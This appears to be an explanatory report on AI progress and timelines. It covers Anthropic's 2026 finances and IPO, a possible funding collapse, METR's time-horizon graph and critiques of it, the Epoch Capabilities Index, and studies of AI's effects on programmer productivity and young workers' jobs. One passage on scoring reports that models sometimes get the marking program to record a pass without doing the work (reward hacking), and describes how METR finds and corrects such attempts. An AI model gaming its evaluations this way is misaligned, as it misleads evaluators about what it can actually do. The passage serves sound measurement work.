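The reply to Marcus is that today's AI companies have customers who pay a lot. Expert systems had paying customers too, but companies worldwide spent about $3 billion on AI in 1985, in today's money. Anthropic took in more than five times that in the third quarter of 2026.

The 2026 figures come from Anthropic's prospectus. US rules require a prospectus to include audited accounts for full years, but part-year figures are normally unaudited, so it's safest to treat all of Anthropic's 2026 results as unaudited. No auditor has published an opinion on the figures behind Todd's growth rates for OpenAI and Anthropic either.

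Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). Computing costs fell from 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% in the first half of 2026. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Most of its reported $104 billion net loss for the nine months was a non-cash accounting charge. Investors had lent Anthropic money that converts into shares, and accounting rules required the company to record a loss as the shares became more valuable.

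Customers who were already paying for Claude, Anthropic's AI system, a year earlier have also increased their total spending on it about ninefold, even after subtracting those who left. This is the best evidence that Claude isn't another XCON, since companies don't usually buy much more of a product they find too troublesome to maintain.

One reason for caution is that five customers supply about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, and many customers can cut their spending whenever they like. Anthropic hasn't named the five, so it's unclear whether any of its suppliers are among them. Another reason is that growth has slowed. Revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters but rose 47% between the second and third. That is still 4.7x a year, and the slowdown may be due to a shortage of chips. Todd predicted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic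 couldn't keep up its first-quarter pace because there wasn't enough computing power.

About $69.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due within 12 months. Revenue at the third-quarter rate would be $67.8 billion a year, so the company needs either more growth or its savings to pay for those commitments and its staff. It held $131.8 billion at the end of September and raised roughly another $105 billion from share sales in November, so it could get through 2027 even if its revenue stopped growing. The later years are riskier, because about $826 billion falls due after that.

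Investors were still willing to take the risk in November. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on the 19th and raised $81.3 billion, beating SpaceX's June record of $75 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares sold for $83 in the offering, opened at $111.50 and closed at just over $97. The closing price valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, including shares promised to employees, or 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

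A record listing is weak evidence against a bubble, because companies prefer to sell shares when prices are high. US share indexes reached seven-month lows the same day, and Moran notes that the AI rally had been fading as investors worried about capital spending and weaker demand. But the sale makes an immediate funding collapse at Anthropic much less likely, since the company already has the money.

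### Would a funding collapse stop progress?

Senator observes in *Implications for AI Research* that past busts hurt research as well as business. Another bust could do more damage in one respect, because leading AI research now needs enormous numbers of chips. In the 1970s, a researcher who lost a grant could still get a fair amount done with a university computer.

But AI companies have an income that the laboratories of the 1970s lacked. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue covered its computing bill with 45% to spare for other costs. Without new investment, the company could have kept about the same number of chips running if its customers had stayed. Some customers would probably leave in a bust, because it would also hit start-ups that buy AI with investors' money.

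To estimate roughly how much delay a collapse might cause, suppose for illustration that transformative AI needs 1,000 times today's effective compute (raw compute multiplied by the gain from better methods). Effective compute has been growing 15x a year. If spending stayed flat, better chips would still contribute 1.5x a year and better methods 3x, or perhaps 2x if developers ran fewer experiments.

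| What happens from December 2026 | Growth in effective compute | Time to 1,000x | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent growth continues | 15x a year | 2.6 years | mid-2029 |
| Spending stays flat | 4.5x a year | 4.6 years | summer 2031 |
| Spending stays flat and methods improve more slowly | 3x a year | 6.3 years | spring 2033 |
| Spending falls 90% and stays there, and methods improve more slowly | 3x a year after the fall | 8.4 years | mid-2035 |

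So even a severe collapse delays arrival by about six years in this example, far less than the 25 years between the Lisp machine crash and AlexNet. The calculation may overstate the delay in the last case, because bankrupt companies would sell their chips cheaply and the remaining developers would get more compute for their money. But companies short of cash might shift chips from training to serving customers.

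The result depends heavily on the invented figure of 1,000x. If transformative AI needed only another 10x in compute, flat spending would delay it by about eight months. If it needed a new idea that more compute doesn't help to find, the table would be useless.

A possible funding collapse should therefore lower the probability of transformative AI by 2031, but usually not by much. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance if funding continues, thinks a collapse would halve that, and puts the chance of a collapse at 30%. The overall probability falls to 51%.

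### Signs of a winter beginning

The rental price of AI chips is probably the best early sign of a funding collapse. It normally drops about 30% a year as newer chips arrive, but Todd found that it rose 30% over four months in early 2026. A fall much faster than 30% a year, without a big improvement in new chips, would suggest that developers had more computing power than they could use.

Spending by existing customers is another sign to watch. Anthropic's figure of 900% can fall a long way without cause for alarm, since no company grows that fast for long. A figure below 100% would mean that its existing customers were spending less in total than a year before, which is roughly what happened to expert systems. It would also be a bad sign if Anthropic gave notice on the SpaceX contract without replacing the capacity, or if suppliers stopped investing in their customers.

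Share prices are less reliable. Most of Anthropic's earlier shareholders can't sell all their shares for up to 180 days after the listing, so the price could drop around May 2027 simply because many of them want to sell.

In a capability plateau, several companies would train larger models and find them hardly better than the old ones. One disappointing model wouldn't be enough to show a plateau. In a deliberate slowdown, developers would hold back training or releases while customers kept buying the existing models, so chip prices and revenue might stay high.

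## The graph of how long a task AI can complete

Training compute and company revenue are only indirect evidence of what AI can do. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tries to measure it directly. Its best-known graph plots AI models by release date and "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that a model completes about half the time. The time horizon was two seconds in 2019 and about a working week by late 2026. If the trend continues, then well before December 2031 AI will be able to do software projects that take a person a year.

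Any task takes a person some amount of time, so METR could use that time to put GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent paragraph, on the same scale as models that write whole programs. Ordinary benchmarks can't give such a long trend because models soon score nearly full marks, and researchers then bring in harder tests whose scores can't be compared with the old ones.

### From timed tasks to a trend line

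*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The 66 shortest take a person between one and 30 seconds. In one, the model has to identify which of four files is a shell script (a file of commands). Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster. The last seven are machine learning research problems that take eight hours each. A computer marks all 170 tasks.

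METR then hired skilled professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks. They made over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person took an hour and another took four, the task counts as two hours long. METR's researchers estimated the length of the 21 tasks for which they had no human attempts.

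Each model made about eight attempts at each task, using software that let it run commands and see the results. METR counted each attempt as a pass or a fail and fitted a curve to the model's record:

P(success) = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here *t* is how long the task takes a human, and *h* and *β* are fitted to the model's results. When *t* = *h*, the logarithms cancel and the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. *β* determines how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If *β* = 1 (with natural logarithms), the formula simplifies to *h*/(*h* + *t*). A model with a 16-hour horizon would then have a 94% chance at a one-hour task, 80% at a four-hour task and 29% at a 40-hour task.

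The last step was to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. The slope gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240.

A simple calculation helps explain why the growth might be exponential. Suppose a task is a chain of steps and a single uncorrected mistake ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing 69 steps. If developers halve its error rate, it has the same chance of finishing 138. Transcripts give this explanation some support. Kwa and colleagues attributed 12 of 31 failed attempts by a version of GPT-4 to the model repeating something that had already failed. For the later model o1, they attributed only 2 of 32 failures to such repetition, although in 16 it gave up too early.

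According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon measures difficulty, and AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. People often mistake the horizon for the time an AI can work on its own. A large set of short tasks also doesn't count as a long task. A thousand one-hour maths problems are still one-hour tasks, because they could be split among a thousand people.

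The horizon also averages over very uneven results. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Knowing that a task takes two hours is therefore much less useful for predicting whether GPT-5 can do it than "50%" suggests.

### Readings up to November 2026

Most of the readings below come from a list in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). They don't all come from the same set of tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes on METR's original tasks but about three hours on the later ones.

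| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

The 2026 figures are much less certain than the earlier ones. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it passes, and Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest in the collection. The bottom of its interval is below the estimate of about six hours for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, so the apparent doubling could be noise.

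By May, METR was warning that it couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) tested it on just five tasks chosen for their relevance to AI research, including a contest to train a small language model on a limited budget.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the graph on 20 November with much longer tasks. Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. Both figures come from The Information, as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), so it's best to treat them as approximate. The working-week figure is close to Benjamin Todd's estimate, cited by Naam, of 30 to 40 hours for the best available models.

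These results are a fair test of the older trend, because Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote down what it implied before they came in. In January 2026 she calculated that the 2019–2025 trend would put the best horizon at somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Her own guess was 24 hours, with a one in five chance of more than about 40. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written after the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts much too conservative. If a working week is about 40 hours, the best horizon reached roughly twice what the old trend implied for the end of 2026, and did so months before then.

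### Three doubling times

The doubling time of 207 days is an average over six years. METR (2026) revised the graph in January with more long tasks, and its new fits gave 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Most of the difference comes from the later starting dates rather than the new tasks, since the revised fit for the whole period since 2019 is 196 days.

The trend has become steeper, so a later starting date gives a shorter doubling time. In the table of readings, the horizon grew tenfold in the 21 months from GPT-4 to o1, doubling about every 190 days. It then grew 18-fold in the 14 months from o1 to Opus 4.6, doubling about every 100 days. A line from GPT-4 straight to Opus 4.6 averages the two periods and gives a doubling time of about 140 days.

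These differences in doubling time produce large differences in annual growth. A horizon that doubles every 207 days grows 3.4x a year. At 131 days it grows 6.9x, and at 89 days 17x.

It isn't obvious which rate to use for a forecast. A fit since 2019 includes years before companies trained models to reason or use tools, so it may be a poor guide to current methods. A fit since 2024 includes fewer models and relies heavily on the newest and noisiest measurements. METR also calculated the 89-day figure before March 2026, when it corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements. The November figure of 3.6 months, about 110 days, falls between the two later fits, and 90 to 130 days seems the most sensible range for the recent pace. The acceleration is hard to dismiss as an accident of measurement, because Kwa and colleagues had already found that o3 was above the long-run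 line by more than chance would easily explain.

### From 16 hours to a working year

A full-time job takes about 2,000 hours a year, which is 125 times Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon. The horizon has to double about seven times to reach a working year, since 2^7 is 128. The table counts from May 2026, when METR published the 16-hour figure.

| Doubling time | Time to 2,000 hours | Date | Further growth by the end of 2031 |
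|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.7 years | January 2028 | 76,000x |
| 131 days | 2.5 years | November 2028 | 440x |
| 207 days | Just under 4 years | April 2030 | 8x |

All three dates are inside the five-year window, so choosing between the doubling times can't settle the dispute. It depends on whether the trend lasts and whether AI with such a horizon would transform anything. The last column helps with the second question. If the horizon overstates what AI can do in real jobs by a factor of 8, even the slowest trend reaches a true working year by the end of 2031. If the factor is 100, only the two faster trends reach it by then.

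METR says it has seen no evidence that growth is slowing. In 2025 it found that an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots off to infinity. But the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential, so a good fit so far can't rule out a slowdown.

The forum post *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about 10x a year in early 2026 and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once a sizable share of spending on compute went to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. A company that uses 1% of its computing power for this training can increase that tenfold without buying more chips, while one that already uses half can at most double it. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still 10x a year, so there was no clear sign of the slowdown by November.

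Compute could also run short. Suppose each doubling of the horizon takes the same multiple of effective compute. If flat spending cut the growth of effective compute from 15x to 4.5x a year, every doubling would take 1.8 times as long. A doubling time of 131 days would become 236, and the horizon would reach a working year in late 2030. A doubling time of 207 days would become 373, and the horizon would reach a working year in 2033. The assumption of a fixed multiple is shaky, because horizons grew faster after 2024 without a matching jump in the growth of training compute. Gary Marcus thinks much of the recent gain came from tools built around the models, such as code interpreters and programs that check answers (Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*). If so, a shortage of compute would matter less, but nobody knows how much more these tools can add.

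### Tidy tasks and real jobs

Kwa and colleagues wrote that if their results held for real software work, within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take a person a month. Many readers took this to mean AGI in five years. In Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, Steve Newman objected that the study measured only technical and reasoning tasks, at which AI is unusually good. He added that progress on other tasks may be slower, just as wind turbines have become cheaper more slowly than solar panels, although both get cheaper as production grows.

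His other point is that the tasks are too tidy. Each comes with complete instructions, requires no cooperation and has a result that a program can mark. METR scored its longer tasks for "messiness" on a 16-point scale that counts features of real work, such as limited resources or a situation that changes along the way. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin goes further, arguing that the graph is almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

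METR replies that a task's messiness and subject seem to affect the horizon's length more than its growth rate. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar pace. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen, although much of the data was less reliable. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

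That is a good reply to Witkin, but making it means conceding a lot. If AI is 1,000 times worse at some essential kind of work than at software, it needs ten more doublings to catch up there. That takes less than two and a half years at 89 days per doubling, which fits in the window, but too long at 131 or 207 days. The messiness result covers only tasks that range from tidy to slightly messy, so it can't show that the trend is the same for a research paper.

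The November update tested some of this directly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning relies on checkable answers, so it is much harder to use for choosing a research direction, where it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. Newman's objection therefore still has force after more than a year of fast progress. But a single round of results can't show whether models are improving slowly at such work or had not yet reached a useful standard by November.

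### The human times

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis object to measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes people at all (Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*). One of METR's tasks, writing code that matches payments across time zones and currencies, took people nearly 24 hours on average and has 3,000 words of instructions. A task like that can take a long time because it has many fiddly details, rather than because any part of it requires deep thought.

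Still, task length predicts how well models do on average. In the 2025 paper, a linear fit of success rates against the logarithm of the time humans take explained 83% of the variation. Length predicts results on any single task much less well, as GPT-5's all-or-nothing results show.

Witkin objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis in November to test how much this could matter. METR had ignored failed human attempts, which makes tasks look shorter than they are, because some of the people who failed would have needed longer. Including those attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. If all the human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3, or a little over one doubling, which takes between three and a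 half and eight months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The slope could still be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short, so the newest models' measured horizons would be too low and the real trend would be faster than the graph shows.

A more serious problem is that the people METR timed were new to each task. METR compared outside contractors with the staff who maintain its code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix the same problems. The AI results matched what the contractors' times would predict. A 2,000-hour horizon might therefore correspond to between 110 and 400 hours of work by an employee who knows the project. Correcting for that takes another two to four doublings, and the slowest trend leaves time for three within the five years.

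### Success half the time, and cheating

Marcus also points out that a 50% success rate is a low bar. An employer would soon fire a programmer who failed at half of their tasks. The 80% horizons in the 2025 paper were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, though they doubled at nearly the same rate. For Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon was about four hours, according to the chart that Naam reproduces. Making up a factor of four takes two more doublings, or six months at the fastest rate and 14 at the slowest. On the slowest trend, AI would then complete tasks that take a person a working year, with 80% success, in mid-2031, still just inside the five-year window.

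The delay grows as the required success rate rises. Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of four, so *β* is 1 and the simple formula applies. For a 99% chance of success, a task has to be 1/99 as long as the 50% horizon, or about ten minutes. Reaching 2,000 hours at 99% would take nearly seven more doublings than reaching it at 50%. That moves the date to September 2029 on the fastest trend, early 2031 on the middle one and 2034 on the slowest. METR says it has too few tasks to measure a 99% horizon, so these figures depend entirely on the untested assumption that the curve keeps its shape at that level.

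It isn't clear that AI needs to be so reliable, though. METR's professionals succeeded in only 286 of their 558 attempts at the longer tasks. If a failure does little harm and is easy to detect, an employer can run the AI several times and keep the version that works. But an 80% success rate is far too low for work where a mistake could bring down a bank's payment system.

Scores also depend on how METR counts cheating. Models sometimes get the marking program to record a pass without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for suspicious attempts, has several people review them and corrects the scores. Suppose a model passes half of its attempts at 16-hour tasks, and a fifth of those passes turn out to be cheating. Its horizon by the simple formula is 16 hours if cheating counts as a pass, 12.8 if METR throws those attempts out and 10.7 if it counts them as failures.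 The gap is less than one doubling, but it would matter more if newer models cheated more often, since counting cheating as a pass would then make the trend look steeper than it is.

### No agreed finishing line

Nobody has established how long a time horizon an AI would need to count as AGI, let alone as transformative AI. A working year is a round number, and there are reasons to think it's too high and other reasons to think it's too low.

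Newman notes that most people's jobs don't require much planning more than a month ahead. An AI that could do anything a person can do remotely in a month would be ready to automate much of the economy, even with a horizon far below 2,000 hours. Kwa and colleagues expected AI to reach a one-month horizon (167 hours) on their own kind of task between mid-2028 and mid-2031, which now looks too late. If GPT-6 Astra had a 40-hour horizon in September 2026, AI needs only two more doublings, which would take until November 2027 even at 207 days each. But the graph covers only tasks that a computer can mark, so reaching one month on it wouldn't show that an AI can do *anything* a person can do in a month.

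On the other hand, an AI could have a one-year horizon and still be unable to replace an employee. METR itself says that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could do an experienced professional's eight-hour workday, which usually involves other people and unwritten knowledge. The AI Futures Project uses the horizon to help predict when a company would rather lose its programmers than its coding AI, so its dates depend partly on a guess about how long the horizon must be for that to happen.

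For practical reasons, METR may also never measure a one-year horizon directly, and would have to estimate both the human times and the curve. Timing five people on a single 2,000-hour task would take five person-years of work. Many year-long projects can also be split into parts that different people could do at the same time, and METR doesn't count such projects as long tasks.

### The same trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index

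The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives a partial check, because it covers many benchmarks and doesn't use human times. Epoch AI assumes that each model has an overall ability *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *α*. A model's expected score on a benchmark is then

σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)),

and Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the scores at once. The formula is nearly the same as METR's, except that Epoch AI works out difficulty from the models' own results. Two models can therefore be on the same scale even if they never took the same test, as long as other models connect the tests.

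The best score was about 126 for GPT-4, 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI estimates that it rose about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The rate has changed little since. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 for Epoch AI's, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Growth on Anthropic's internal version has sped up more, to 1.9 times its rate before October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

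Points on the index have no natural meaning, but we can roughly convert them into time horizons using Naam's rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. If the index rises eight points a year, the horizon doubles every 228 days. At 14 points a year it doubles every 130 days, and at 16.4 every 111. METR's doubling times are 207 days for the long-run trend, 131 since 2023 and about 110 in the November update.

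The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule of thumb comes from models that are also on METR's graph. But the match does make it unlikely that the speed-up since 2024 comes only from METR's choice of tasks or the people it timed. The ECI also counts against the most dramatic reading of the graph, because progress on the index sped up once, in 2024, and has been fairly steady since. Marcus notes that Mythos Preview was close to the existing ECI trend when its time horizon caused alarm in May.

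The index can't show whether the time horizon applies to ordinary jobs. Most benchmarks, like METR's original tasks, have answers that are quick to check, so both measures could be accurate for tests but not for those jobs.

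## Measurements of AI in real work

Researchers can check whether gains on tests carry over to jobs by having people do some of their ordinary work with AI and some without it. Most of these studies cover programmers, who took up AI early and leave detailed records of their work. Programming is also one of the things AI does best, so the results probably overstate how much AI helps other workers.

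### Programmers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial, in which 16 programmers listed real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers allowed AI on a random selection of the 246 tasks and banned it on the rest. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI. They had defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI on it, so they couldn't make AI look useful by writing longer code or splitting one job into three.

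This result is compatible with the time-horizon graph, even though the tasks took about two hours each and OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of nearly two hours that spring. The graph uses the times of people new to each project. If such people took 5 to 18 times as long here too, a two-hour task would count as 10 to 36 hours on the graph. By the simple formula *h*/(*h* + *t*), where *h* is the model's horizon and *t* is the task's length, o3 would have succeeded at only 5–15% of such tasks. A model with a 40-hour horizon would succeed at 53–80%, so the slowdown of early 2025 is a poor guide to late 2026.

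METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had been in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero.

The true savings were probably larger. Some programmers wouldn't join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30–50% of those METR surveyed kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. A programmer might have eight two-hour jobs on which AI makes no difference and one 20-hour job that AI cuts to two hours. AI would halve her total time, from 36 hours to 18, but if she kept the long job out of the trial, METR would record no saving. One participant admitted to avoiding almost exactly this kind of task. METR therefore considers the trial very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up. METR's *Progress Report* (2026)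 calls the speed-up "material acceleration", which is likely but goes beyond what the measurements can support.

Surveys don't require anyone to give up AI, but they rely on people's guesses. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed the speed and the value of their work. Speed means how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value means how much more useful the worker's total output is to the team. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in half an hour instead of a day. That is a large gain in speed, but she wouldn't have built the dashboard without AI, and it may barely improve her project. The median answer for speed was 3x, while the medians for value ranged from 1.4x to 2x, depending on how the question was worded.

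Value matters more for forecasting, and even these value figures may be too high. Respondents recalled a 1.3x gain for March 2025, when the programmers in the first trial were slower with AI but thought they were faster. METR's own staff, who know about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

### From code to finished software

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used company records to track 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a package of code changes that a developer submits for review. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

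Because output might have risen without AI, he and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46x. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use. The size of the gain is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. One stricter method gave a gain of only about 14%, though it probably understates an effect that grows over time.

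The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but 12% in older ones, where it could easily be due to chance. This fits METR's first trial, in which people worked on large, mature projects. A lot of important software is old, so results from new code may be a poor guide to how fast AI can change organizations such as banks.

The median pull request nearly doubled in size, so developers weren't gaming the target by splitting up their work. The extra code doubled the load on each reviewer. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes than before, so there was no sudden collapse in quality, but He and colleagues couldn't tell how much the extra code achieved. The company also wanted AI to succeed and put no limit on its use, so these results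 are closer to an upper bound than an average.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the code further, until developers released software to users. They matched more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with similar developers from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

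| What the developer produces | Output after adopting AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Demirer and colleagues explain the falling numbers by "weak links". Finished software needs both code and human effort such as review, and a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which measures how easily AI's output can stand in for human effort. For a single stage of production in which both matter equally, that gives

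*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3),

where *X* is the amount of code, *H* is human effort on the next stage, *Y* is the stage's output, and all three start at 1. If developers produce 2.8 times as much code with the same human effort, output rises to 1.24. With infinite code it would rise only to 1.26. The equal weights are for illustration, but with any weights there is a ceiling, and better coding tools alone can't raise it.

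Getting people to use the software may be another bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, most sharply on Apple's App Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't increased. The data exclude software that companies build for their own use, which may be where coding agents help most.

The ceiling on output disappears if AI learns to do every later stage as well as a person. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI took over much of the reviewing in under a year. But if even one essential stage still needs people, their time becomes the new limit. Much of the disagreement about timelines is about whether such a stage will remain.

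### Profits

If AI were already transforming companies, some of the gains should appear in their profits. For *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June. Eight in ten said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% credited AI with any of their organisation's earnings before interest and tax. That share was about the same as in 2025, even though organisations were using AI more and the share of large ones scaling up AI agents had risen from 27% to 40%.

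The 37% figure is a crude measure because a company that earned 0.1% more from AI counts the same as one that earned 20% more. The average effect could therefore grow a lot without changing the figure. But the share of respondents who attributed at least 5% of earnings to AI, and called its effect significant, also stayed at about 6%. Competition could explain some of this, because companies that all cut their costs may pass the savings on to customers.

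AI has also shrunk workforces less often than respondents expected. In 2025, the share who expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year was about double the share who now say it did. The share expecting cuts rose again in 2026, to 39%.

### Young workers' jobs

The strongest sign of AI in employment data is among workers at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used US payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, found no widespread job losses from AI up to June 2026. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations had fallen about 11% since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, while employment in the other three fifths had grown about 10%. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the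 others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap had been 15% a year earlier. It came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, and experienced workers had no comparable gap.

Other economists doubt that AI is the cause. Google economists blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Another possible cause is remote work. Jobs done entirely on a computer are easy to do from home and are also good candidates for AI, so the two effects are hard to tell apart. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, tried to separate them with data on 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in four countries. High exposure to either AI or remote work, taken alone, predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When Lambert and Schindler included both, the effect of remote work remained and that of AI often vanished.

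The timing also counts against AI as the explanation for the fall in junior hiring. The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that the fall began about six months before ChatGPT came out. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles, also finds that graduates' difficulties in exposed occupations began some months before the release. Employ America points out that even in September 2023, only 3.7% of US firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI.

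AI almost certainly didn't start the decline, but may have prolonged it. Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025, and the gap kept widening in 2026, long after interest rates had peaked. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap when they control for remote work. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, which would be surprising if remote work or interest rates were the cause. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys. They don't claim to have shown that AI caused it.

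Researchers also disagree about which young people are affected. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) found the fall in exposed occupations among young workers without a degree, whereas the usual story is about unemployed graduates. The dispute matters less for timelines than it may seem. Even if AI caused the whole gap, the result would be that some young people missed out on a first job in certain occupations while total employment kept growing. That's serious for them, but a far smaller change than an industrial revolution.

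### Two arguments for slow change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would expect results like these. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and then people and institutions change how they work to benefit from those products. Faster invention does little to speed up that last step. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electricity until they redesigned their factories around it, which took about 40 years.

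Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a sepsis prediction tool that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Hospitals have good reason to test such tools for a long time before relying on them, however fast AI improves.

Comparisons with electricity probably exaggerate the delay for office work, because an employer can adopt a new AI model without rebuilding anything. At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests written by AI rose from almost none to about 90% in roughly a year. But that company was unusually keen to use AI, and even there output took ten months to double. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also depends on AI continuing to need people to adapt to it. In late 2025 they agreed, in a joint statement with members of the AI Futures Project, that AGI that could do whatever people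 can do wouldn't be a normal technology if it were developed and deployed soon.

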